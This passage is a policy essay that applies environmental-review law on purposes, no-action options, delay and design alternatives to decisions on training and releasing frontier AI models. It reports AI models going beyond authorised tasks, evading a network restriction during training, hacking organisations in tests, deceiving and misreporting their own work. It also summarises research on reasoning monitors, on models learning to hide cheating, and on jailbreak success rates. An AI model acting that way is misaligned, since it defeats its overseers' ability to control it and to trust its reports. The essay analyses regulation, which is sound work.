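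The judges accepted that a single new lake was "maybe, even probably" the best answer, but objected that the Corps had assumed this without checking. They were also not persuaded by a possible contract under which Marion would supply the district, because private agreements cannot limit the public's interest in the environment. Eight years after Marion's first proposal, the court ordered the permit cancelled.

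In *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, considered a purpose statement that mixed public and private goals. Kaiser, a mining company, wanted to turn its disused iron mine at Eagle Mountain, near Joshua Tree National Park in California, into the largest landfill in the United States. It offered to trade other land for some of the federal land around the mine. The impact statement listed four purposes: meeting southern California's long-term need for landfill space, providing a long-term income, finding a use for the mine's by-products, and planning the future of an old workers' settlement on the site.

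The court accepted only the first as a purpose of the Bureau of Land Management. The other three were Kaiser's, and the bureau had used all four to rule out landfills elsewhere and schemes to divert waste. It had studied six options in detail, but every one except no action led to a landfill of some sort.

Judge Stephen Trott, dissenting, thought the majority had misunderstood a joint project that would benefit both sides. He noted that the impact statement spent twelve pages on the shortage of landfill space and that Kaiser's costs exceeded $50 million, and he argued that the law required the bureau to acknowledge what Kaiser wanted. *9th Circuit declines to rehear National Parks & Conservation Assoc. v. BLM* (Middleton, 2010), a comment for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, also describes the exchange as one that should have benefited everyone. If so, that is an argument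 for approving the landfill, but it does not explain why a study of how to dispose of southern California's waste should leave out the other ways of doing it.

### Whose goals count

The Toledo and Eagle Mountain courts stated almost the same test, and the Ninth Circuit quoted the D.C. Circuit on the danger of narrow objectives. But the courts differed over how far a private goal could limit the alternatives. In Toledo, the port authority's wish to revive its own city was enough to exclude every other city. In Eagle Mountain, the bureau could consider Kaiser's goals but could not use them to exclude options that met the public need.

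The Seventh Circuit went furthest and looked past the applicant's plan to the general goal behind it. Thomas had already rejected that approach when discussing an earlier case from the same court. He argued that the statute requires alternatives to the agency's action, not to the applicant's project, and that nobody had explained how to tell a general goal from a specific one, or who should do it. The second objection is serious. "Supply water" is more general than "build one reservoir", but "help southern Illinois prosper" is even more general and would admit almost any alternative. The Marion judges partly answered this objection by reasoning that the agency should at least have looked at the excluded option unless it was absurd.

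Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, thought the Toledo decision appeared to narrow the alternatives an agency must study when it issues a permit, and they proposed a way to reconcile it with earlier law. Congress has since changed the law further in the applicant's favor. The 2023 clause refers to the purpose and need "of the proposal". The D.C. Circuit quoted those words in *Healthy Gulf v. FERC* (2024) when it upheld a regulator's study of alternatives to a gas export terminal. The 2026 law ties the alternatives to the sponsor's goals. A legislature that copied today's NEPA into an AI law would therefore give the developer's wishes more weight than any of these three courts did.

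In each of these cases, a federal agency was responsible for the final study. Under a law like California's, no agency would have that role, so a court that followed Thomas's approach would defer to the applicant.

### One model, three purposes

The model with strong cyber skills from the worked example shows how much the wording of the purpose matters. General release meets all three purposes below. The table shows how each purpose affects four other options, assuming that the law exempts doing nothing from the purpose test.

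| Option | "Release our most capable model this quarter" | "Give defenders a tool for finding software flaws" | "Provide general AI assistance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Stays, by exemption | Stays, by exemption | Stays, by exemption |
| Restricted release to vetted security teams | Stays only if this counts as a "release" | Stays | Drops out |
| A narrower model, built for security work | Drops out | Stays, if feasible | Drops out on its own |
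| A rival's model | Drops out | Stays, if defenders can get it and it works | Stays |

Suppose a developer states its purpose as "release our most capable model this quarter." "Our" rules out a rival's model, "most capable" rules out a narrower one, and "this quarter" rules out waiting. Restricted release remains an alternative only if giving the model to vetted teams counts as releasing it, and the developer may well say that it meant release to everyone. The assessment would then leave out restricted release, the option with the highest score.

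This purpose would fail the Eagle Mountain test because every part of it is a goal of the company. It might fail even in the court that decided the Toledo case, because it leaves only one option. A competent lawyer would instead write something like "Keep our customers supplied with the most capable assistance available," which sounds more like a service to the public but leaves nearly the same alternatives.

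If the stated purpose is to *give defenders a tool for finding software flaws*, all four options can stay, including the rival's model, which the developer cannot release. Buckley cited an earlier case about a hydroelectric plant in which the alternatives included buying power from other producers. A defender who can buy a good enough tool elsewhere is in a similar position.

The developer could fairly object that this purpose leaves out students, chemists and everyone else who would use the model. The purpose should therefore determine which options the assessment compares, but not which of their effects it counts. For example, the assessment would still count the benefits of general release to chemists.

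The purpose *provide general AI assistance* is in one respect the broadest of the three. A rival's model meets it, as do the developer's own older models, and the list of alternatives could grow until it reached Thomas's second limit. But it excludes restricted release, which was the best option in the example, because restricted release offers nothing to people outside the security teams. The Seventh Circuit's rule of thumb, that a broader purpose means a wider range of alternatives, therefore needs some care. A purpose with a vague goal can still demand a great deal of each option, as this one does by requiring a single product to do everything.

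Requiring one model to serve both groups is like requiring a single reservoir in the Marion case. Many people want help with ordinary tasks, and defenders want a tool that finds flaws, but these needs can be met by separate products. The developer could release a general model with weaker cyber skills and give a stronger one only to vetted teams. That option is not absurd, so under the Marion judges' reasoning it belongs on the list of alternatives to consider.

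### Can a general model have a purpose?

All of this assumes that someone can state a useful purpose for a general model. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, doubts this in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote soon after the 2024 presidential election about state laws on algorithmic discrimination, with a Colorado law as his main example. The laws covered both developers and businesses that use AI, and required impact assessments before a system went into use.

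Ball grants that an impact assessment might suit a bank that trains a model on old loan records to predict who will repay. The model has a single purpose, the records may reflect past discrimination, and the project is already so slow and expensive that another check would add little delay or expense.

Ball's counterexample is a dentist who asks a general model for help with invoices and routine forms. Within a minute, the model designs a system that could cut paperwork time by 80%. It also builds a pricing model, which the dentist didn't ask for, that could raise revenue by 11–14%. New prices might affect some protected groups more than others, so the dentist probably has to write an assessment. The assessment begins with the system's purpose and intended uses, which the dentist doesn't know yet. Trying the model out would help, but the law requires the assessment first. Ball expects businesses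 to respond with central committees, rigid plans and surveillance of employees, and he would exempt general models completely.

His first premise is that an assessment must start from uses. This is largely true of discrimination, because a model that sets unfair prices in one office may write harmless letters in another. An assessment of catastrophic risk can start from the harm instead. A developer can test whether its model finds and exploits software flaws, and then consider who could get hold of the model, without knowing every customer's plans. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, with its short list of causes, fits this approach.

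But the developer can't use a similar shortcut for benefits. To compare general with restricted release, it has to estimate what the excluded users would lose, which depends on what they would have done with the model. Ball's objection therefore still applies to benefits, and is a good reason to distrust precise figures like the 100 and 80 in the worked example.

Ball also assumes that nobody can list the uses of a general model. A developer can't list them all, but it can study how customers used its earlier models, and it decides which uses to advertise. The dentist has no such information, but did have a purpose, which was paperwork. The pricing model was a second proposal with its own obvious purpose, and it closely resembles the bank's loan model. Ball could reply that a general model will produce proposals like this faster than any small business could assess them. That is a strong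 argument against making every user write an assessment, but it matters much less for a developer that releases a few major models a year.

Needing experience to write the report, and the report to get experience, is also much less of a problem for a developer, because it can test a model before release and then widen access in steps. Ball wants businesses to be free to experiment, which is reasonable when a mistake means an unfair price that the dentist can refund. Experimenting freely would be a terrible way to discover the hidden fault in the worked example. Some faults appear only in wide use, which is a reason to compare a staged release with an immediate one.

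Of Ball's points, the warning about rigid plans applies best here. If a developer has to redo its assessment whenever the model's purpose changes, it will choose a purpose so broad that no change can fall outside it, such as "provide general AI assistance."

### Who should fix the purpose

A legislature could write the purpose itself. Environmental Law Reporter's *Miller v. United States* (1981) summarises a case in which Congress had authorised a new water supply for Conway, Arkansas, to replace one that federal activities had put out of use. The Army Corps studied five dam sites, and the court held that the Corps did not have to consider a larger supply for the whole region. Because Congress had set the purpose, no applicant could manipulate it, and the five sites still offered some choice.

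But Congress was dealing with one facility whose function everyone understood. It can hardly write a purpose for every new model, and a general purpose, such as promoting American leadership in AI, would exclude very little that a developer wanted to do. In the Toledo case, broad statutory support for cargo hubs ended up supporting one particular hub. A statute could more usefully prohibit certain kinds of purpose, such as those that name the developer's own product or a release date.

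The Eagle Mountain decision suggests a second remedy, which is to make the developer state the purpose as a public need by naming people outside the company and explaining what they lack. The developer's revenue would no longer be a purpose, but it could still count under economic feasibility, since an option that would bankrupt the developer is not realistic. For a general model, the developer could state the few needs that account for most of the expected benefit, then look for options that meet each need separately and options that meet them all. This would avoid Marion's mistake. It would also answer much of Ball's objection, because the developer would list only the main needs without claiming to cover every use. The weakness is that companies are good at describing public needs. Kaiser's twelve pages on landfill space may have been accurate, but the alternatives were still too narrow.

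Someone therefore has to check the statement of purpose, but regulators have a mixed record of doing so. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that the Corps' own rules required it to judge a project's purpose independently, from the public's perspective as well as the applicant's, but the Corps accepted Marion's version. The FAA did ask Burlington about Fort Wayne, but then relied on a letter from the company's chief executive.

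A regulator would learn more from a developer's internal documents than from its assurances. Burlington's consultants had compared the possible sites, and a frontier developer likely has internal papers comparing launch plans. These would show which options the company took seriously before it had any reason to state the model's purpose in a way that excluded them.

Delay is the main argument against such a review. Marion had waited eight years and still had no new water supply, and Kaiser's proposal was twenty years old when the Ninth Circuit first ruled on it. Few models will stay at the frontier for even a fraction of that time. But much of the delay came from lawsuits over finished studies. Giving a regulator a few weeks to object to a one-page statement of public needs, before the developer studies any options, should cause far less delay. The review would have to come before training,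 because a purpose written later will tend to describe the model the developer has already built.

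## Not training, not deploying, or waiting

"Not deploying" can mean several choices, which avoid different risks and give up different benefits. If an assessment treats them as a single option, the developer will probably describe the most drastic one, in which nobody ever uses the model, because that is the easiest to reject.

### What each option gives up

Several risks in the table involve a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

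| Option | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not training | Everything the model would have done, and whatever testing it would have taught | Harms that the model would have helped to prevent |
| Training without use or release | All practical use, though researchers can still study the model | Theft of the weights; incidents during training and testing |
| Internal use only | All use by outsiders | Theft; misuse by staff; accidents on the company's own systems; a faster and riskier next model |
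| Restricted release | Use by everyone outside the chosen group | All of the above, plus misuse or leaks by a customer |
| Delay | The benefit of the waiting period | The risks of an unreleased model during the wait, then those of release, less whatever the developer has fixed |
| Doing the task without AI | Speed, and work that people cannot do at all | The errors and delays of older methods |

Only the decision not to train a model completely removes the risks from the model itself. In 2026 several agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) caused trouble while their developers were still training or testing them, so keeping them from customers would not have prevented these incidents. During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to stay offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over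 safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google and Meta have reported similar cases. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the incidents have had no significant consequences so far.

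Theft could make an unreleased model more dangerous than a released one. Customers normally use a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests and block some of them, but a thief with the weights can run the model without either safeguard.

If a company uses a model only internally, the public loses nearly all the direct benefits, but the company can still use the model to build a more capable successor. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that research on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait, and that Anthropic decides which research qualifies. An assessment that combined internal use and keeping the model locked up in one "no release" column could miss the risks of internal use, so internal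 use needs its own column.

A proper no-action analysis would include the people whom a withheld model would have helped, which answers the objection that studying all these options ignores them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone who dies during the wait, the loss is permanent. As under NEPA's 2023 clause, the developer would have to consider the lost treatments alongside the prevented attacks. The analysis would also show how much the loss varies between options. A three-month delay might postpone a treatment by about three months, while a decision not to train could postpone it for years.

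### When the assessment has to start

American courts considered timing in a case about a nuclear reactor. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing the liquid-metal fast breeder reactor, which would produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Quimbee's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* puts the federal funding at over $100 million a year.

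The commission accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and had already written one for a test reactor at Hanford, Washington. But it did not think it had to write one for the whole programme. *Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Com'n* (1973) quotes the commission's chairman as saying that the statements dealt with "the particular facility or a particular project". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972), a trial judge had agreed, ruling that the commission needed to write a statement only when it built a demonstration plant.

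The appeals court reversed the ruling. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that if the commission waited until everyone knew the technology worked, it would already have spent enough to close off other options. But a statement written too early would contain too little information to help anyone decide. He proposed four questions for finding the right moment, which also apply fairly well to AI:

| The court's question | A frontier training run | A release |
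|---|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? | Usually likely, within months | The model already works |
| How much do people know about its effects and the alternatives? | Results from earlier models and small trial runs | Test results for this model |
| How far do present commitments close off options? | Money and computing time are spent, and the training data and much of the design become fixed | Customers come to depend on the model, and no one can recall published weights |
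| How severe would the effects be if it succeeded? | As severe as its expected abilities allow | The same, but now with evidence from tests |

According to the summary of the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the breeder reactor programme needed an environmental impact statement at once because it had moved at an accelerated pace beyond pure research towards a competitive industry, and investment in it was likely to restrict future alternatives. A headnote adds that the statement should cover alternatives to the programme, their foreseeable effects and any irretrievable commitment of resources. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) describes the decision as going significantly further than *Calvert Cliffs* because it applied NEPA to the earliest phases of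 a programme.

A training run resembles the breeder programme on every question except how much information is available, because the developer will know less than it would like. By release it knows far more but has fewer options, so one assessment can't serve both the decision to train and the decision to release. A short assessment before training could use what the developer has learned from earlier models to compare the plan with not training, training later and training a different model. A fuller one before release could use the test results. If the developer planned heavy internal use before release, that would need an assessment too.

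An assessment at launch can recommend releasing a model that an earlier assessment would have recommended against building, because the money for training has already been spent. Suppose, in the units of the worked example, that training costs 30 and the chance of the hidden fault is 25% instead of 10%. General release would then score 90 − 75 = 15. If general release is the only plan, training the model is a mistake, because the developer would spend 30 to gain 15. Once the model exists, the 30 is gone whatever the developer does, and release beats withholding by 15.

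The court's reasoning has two weaknesses as a precedent. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to let judges use a very similar four-part test to require a statement before an agency had made a formal proposal. An AI law would therefore need to name the event that triggers the assessment, such as the start of a training run above a certain size. The breeder also never crowded out other sources of power, and Congress stopped funding its demonstration plant in 1983, so a developer could fairly argue that large investments don't always lock anyone in. But Congress had a decade to change its mind about the breeder, while a developer may go from the start of training to launch within a year.

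### What three months of delay are worth

Delay is easier to evaluate than never deploying, because both its cost and what it might achieve are limited. In the worked example, three months at 5 a month cost 15. Suppose the developer uses the time for testing that has a 70% chance of finding and fixing the hidden fault if it exists. With a 10% chance of the fault and a harm of 300, the testing saves, on average,

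0.1 × 0.7 × 300 = 21.

Delay wins by 6 and raises the score of general release from 60 to 66. If *q* is the chance that testing finds and fixes the fault, the saving is 30*q*, which equals the cost of 15 when *q* is 0.5. (The delay also avoids three months of ordinary misuse, worth 1.5, which would lower the break-even point to 0.45.)

The developer needs to estimate *q* only well enough to tell whether its testers are more likely than not to succeed. It can look for evidence by planting faults in other models and counting how many the testers find. The decision also depends on the probability of the fault. If that were 5%, the same testing would save only 10.5, and the developer should release at once.

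Delaying release to test the model has some value even when nobody can repair the fault. Suppose the testers find the fault 70% of the time when it exists, and the developer scraps the model whenever they do. There is a 90% chance that no fault exists and the release yields 75, a 7% chance that the developer scraps the model and gets 0, and a 3% chance that the testers miss the fault and the release yields −225. The average is 60.75, slightly above the 60 for immediate release.

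A duty to study delay need not amount to a ban, even though a regulator can always think of another test. In the example, the remaining risk from the fault after the first three months is 0.1 × 0.3 × 300 = 9. Another three months would cost 15, so even perfect testing would not justify the delay, and the developer could publish that calculation as its reason for going ahead.

The result changes if the fault would cause harm of 3,000. The remaining risk would then be 90, and more waiting would be worthwhile as long as the tests had a reasonable chance of finding something. The delay would follow from the size of the danger, and a developer who might call it a ban could still release the model after publishing the figures if the duty were procedural. A more practical worry is that the assessment itself could take too long, which a legislature can address with a deadline.

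The developer can also combine delay with restricted release by giving the model to vetted security teams during the three months of testing and releasing it generally afterwards. If the benefits and harms of restricted release are spread evenly over 20 months, those three months add 12 of benefit and 1.2 of harm. The total is 66 + 10.8 = 76.8, compared with 66 for delay alone and 72 for permanent restriction. An assessment that covered each option only separately would omit this plan.

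### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently chosen several of these options voluntarily, so the options are hard to dismiss as unrealistic. The companies' published reasons are of some use, but they leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the decisions.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That estimate covers only Anthropic's loss. A public assessment would also need to estimate what the people with early access achieved, what everyone else lost and how much misuse the restriction prevented.

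OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a technical report on the models' safety, says that the company believed in broad access but would start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, justifies the safeguards in its introduction on the ground that they "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That judgement concerns whether the risk was low enough, not whether another month with the trusted partners would have been better.

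OpenAI combined general and restricted release with GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web (2026), the public version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, while vetted security teams would get a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. This is close to the two-product option that an assessment would have to consider under the Marion judges' reasoning, so a developer would struggle to claim that nobody knows how to do it.

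**Shelving a finished model.** In late September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it difficult to balance that persistence against staying within limits.

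OpenAI compared the new model with the one its customers already used, which is the right no-action alternative for an upgrade. If OpenAI withholds an upgrade, customers keep the older model and lose only the improvement. That loss is much smaller than the full value of the new model, which a developer might be tempted to count instead.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The wait may well have produced a better model, but OpenAI is not known to have published full results for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how much better. The release does show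 that a developer can hold back a model without abandoning the product.

The company also paused training of its most capable systems after the September incident. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The pause is more like the delay in the example than the cancelled launch is, because it gave OpenAI time to fix a known fault.

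**Postponing training.** Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and wanted at least six weeks to protect the weights and improve alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

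That paragraph compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors. It doesn't estimate how much the new protections would reduce the chance of theft, or what users would lose by getting the model later. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but someone outside the company would need to know what result would satisfy it.

Critics doubt that the delay changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, but accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. These disputes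 concern the baseline, and Anthropic could have settled most of them by giving a regulator its training schedule in advance. A compulsory assessment before training would create such a record.

Companies have sometimes held models back without a law requiring them to consider it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Such cases don't show that a law is unnecessary, because the known ones are those in which a company held something back and wanted people to know it. Nobody has a comparable record of the launches in which a company considered waiting and decided against it, which are the decisions an outsider would most want to check.

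### Doing the task without AI

A no-action analysis also has to describe how people would do the work without the model. Developers have little reason to include this, because the comparison usually makes the model's benefits look smaller. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that many tools for responsible AI concentrate on technical stages and neglect influential ones such as the value proposition, when someone decides what the system is for. Their framework for outside review runs from that stage through monitoring. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance. Both tools have a definite task that staff could do in some other way.

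For a general model, the developer can limit this comparison to the main public needs it serves. For the cyber model, one such need is finding software flaws. Companies already hire people to look for them, pay outsiders who report them, and run programs that feed random data into software until something breaks. They can also rewrite old code in languages that prevent some kinds of flaw. The developer should ask how much of the model's work these methods would do over the same 20 months.

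Suppose they would deliver 40% of the benefit in the worked example. General release would then add 60 instead of 100, and restricted release 48 instead of 80. If the harms stay the same, general release scores 60 − 40 = 20 and restricted release scores 48 − 8 = 40. The advantage of restriction grows from 12 to 20 because the users it excludes can get part of the benefit elsewhere.

Attackers have older methods too, and a fair comparison has to include them. If attackers could also do 40% of the damage without the model, every figure would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would not change. The result depends on whether defenders or attackers have the better substitute. Defenders may have the worse one where skilled staff are scarce, such as in a small hospital that can't afford an expert to search its software. Evidence of this would give a developer a much stronger case for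 releasing the model than a general claim that AI saves time.

This comparison is least informative for tasks that people can't do at all. If a model finds a flaw that human reviewers have missed for twenty years, the flaw would probably remain without AI. The developer should then report the full value of the model's work, along with the chance that an attacker will use the model to find the same flaw before anyone repairs it.

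### Making the comparison compulsory

Amodei argues against a pause, and in the November essay he also describes Anthropic's founding idea as reducing the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. Both arguments address the no-action alternative, but only for the whole technology or the whole company. Neither shows whether a particular model should be released in March or June. A mandatory assessment would have to address that question with evidence, including evidence for any claim that a rival would release a similar model anyway.

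If the company records before launch what it expects from three more months of testing, others can compare that prediction with what happened. The next assessment could use the results, for example by checking how often the company's testers found serious faults in the last few months before a release.

The objection best supported by experience is that the exercise becomes an empty formality. American agencies include a no-action alternative in every impact statement and seldom choose it. An agency can easily write a page explaining that doing nothing would not achieve the project's purpose, and a company with a launch date could do the same. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a deeper version of this worry. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that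 companies may continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

They are probably right that nobody can supply a trustworthy probability for the hidden fault. But in the delay example, a reader who distrusts the developer's 10% estimate can still see that, given the other figures, waiting is the better choice only if the risk is above about 7%, and can ask what evidence puts it below that. The analysis would show which assumption the decision to release depended on, so that a regulator or a rival's engineers could investigate it, but it would not certify that the model was safe.

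The assessment can also more easily become a ritual when "no action" means only that the model is never released. Almost any useful product will beat that option, just as general release beat it by 60 in the example. The law should therefore require separate entries for delay, restricted release and internal use, plus an entry for not training if the model has not yet been trained. For delay, the developer could name the tests it would finish in the extra time, the results that would change its decision, and what customers would use in the meantime. A company that had seriously considered waiting could answer from its existing launch papers. Otherwise, it would have to do the work or submit visibly thin entries, which a regulator could send back before the launch.

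## Building the system differently

A design alternative changes the model or the software around it so that the system serves much the same purpose with less risk. Delay and restricted release affect only when people get the model and which people get it. In the worked example, the developer could keep general release and try to reduce the harm of 40 by building the system differently.

Some design alternatives differ from the proposal much more than others. A developer can add a filter to a finished model within weeks, while a system that works on different principles may need years of research. Designs that differ more could remove more of the risk, but there is less evidence that they work. If a law counted only thoroughly tested designs as alternatives, developers would mostly compare their models with slightly modified versions of the same models.

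### From an added filter to a different kind of system

The nearest alternative is the same model with more safeguards. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), trained separate models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. In a test of 10,000 machine-generated attempts to get past the chatbot's safeguards, the screening cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing and made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. However, a determined attacker needs only one method that works, and in a public contest soon afterwards four people got past all eight levels. Screening is also harder for cyber skills than for weapons, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from a defender or a thief. The public version of GPT-6 Astra therefore refuses to write working attacks.

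A developer can also try to build a model that lacks a dangerous ability, most thoroughly by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts. Filtering would probably also do more harm to useful abilities in computer security, where spotting flaws is part of writing good code.

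A narrower model does one kind of work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't break into a network because it doesn't handle computer code. The best evidence on narrow systems for finding software flaws comes from a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025. The entrants' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. But the teams built these systems around general commercial models, so the contest showed that a narrow *product* is feasible but left open whether a narrow *model* would do as well. A narrow security model would also keep the ability that makes the example model dangerous and remove only the unrelated risks.

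A more distant alternative concerns how the model reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, but a developer could instead let a model reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) compared two automated monitors of a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while the one that saw only its actions caught 60%. The paper also found that penalising the model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models given hints acknowledged using them, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time.

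It is unclear whether requiring readable reasoning makes a model much less capable. In 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta taught a small model to reason in numbers instead of words. It solved 97% of the problems in a planning test, compared with 77.5% when it used written steps, but only 34.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9%. These results are very weak evidence about frontier models. Comparing the two designs matters most when a developer plans to give up readable reasoning, because the alternative it would have to consider is the kind of model it already sells.

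Of these designs, the one most unlike the proposed system is an AI that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One forms theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. It could help scientists with research, and it could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that the surrounding software could block the action if that chance was too high.

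In the example, a Scientist AI might estimate how likely a piece of code is to contain a flaw, and a person would decide what to do about it. This would remove the risk that the model attacks something by itself. It would not stop a criminal from asking the same question, and Bengio and colleagues recognise that someone could feed the answers into a program that acts on them. The design is still a proposal. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it, but no known published test compares a full system with a frontier model on useful work or on risk.

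### Five legal questions about design

Lawmakers and judges have faced similar comparisons with cars, reactors, pigments, viruses and hiring tests. They have asked noticeably different questions.

| Law | The question | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| US product liability (Restatement Third, section 2(b)) | Could a reasonable alternative design have reduced the foreseeable risk, and does its absence leave the product not reasonably safe? | The injured person, afterwards |
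| Environmental review of US reactors | Would extra features limit a severe accident, even at a plant that meets the safety standard? | The regulator, before licensing |
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | If the risk is not adequately controlled, do the benefits outweigh it, and is there no suitable alternative? | The company that wants to use the substance |
| 2017 US guidance on pathogen research | Could an equally effective and less risky method address the same scientific question? | The agency that would fund the work |
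| US employment discrimination law | Would another practice meet the employer's need with a less unequal effect? | The worker who complains |

The first question comes from a 1998 restatement of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The injured person must show an alternative design that was practical at the time but, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, need not build a prototype. Courts compare the two designs on overall safety as well as on the accident that happened. A filter that would have stopped one hacker might also stop a hospital from finding the flaw in its own network, and a court should count both effects. *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by the restatement's two drafters, Henderson and Twerski, defends the requirement as the majority position in American courts and notes that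 it applies in most design cases but not all.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply this test to AI. In the copy on Congress.wiki, a claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks "at the time of sale or distribution". Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* describes an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. The page's summary also includes the choice of training data in "design", so a victim could argue that the developer should have filtered the data. The bill went to a committee on 29 September 2025, and BillTrack50 showed no later action as of June 2026.

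Finding alternative designs is much easier in a product liability case because the injury is already known. The victim's engineer can look for a change that would have prevented it, while a developer writing an assessment before release has to anticipate injuries that haven't happened. A frank list of safer designs that the developer rejected would also be strong evidence for a future claimant, so the developer's lawyers may want to keep the list short.

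### Limerick: safe enough, but still worth comparing

The reactor question is closer to the one an AI law would raise. In the 1980s a citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, opposed the licence for a nuclear plant 25 miles from Philadelphia. It wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study features that would reduce the damage from a severe accident, such as a filtered vent for gas building up around a damaged reactor. The NRC refused. It had concluded in a policy statement that existing plants posed "no undue risk", and it argued that environmental law could not require more than nuclear safety law did.

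In 1989 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, rejected that argument. It ruled that even if a plant met the safety standard, the commission still had to give "careful consideration" to designs that might make an accident less harmful. The same reasoning would apply to a model that stayed under the risk ceiling in Anthropic's draft bill.

The judges accepted that the commission could settle a truly general question once, by formal rule. But the harm from an accident depends on who lives nearby, and the commission expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000. The effect of a safeguard on an AI model likewise depends on the model's abilities and its users, so an industry-wide finding that filters are not worthwhile would be weak evidence against using them on an unusually capable model.

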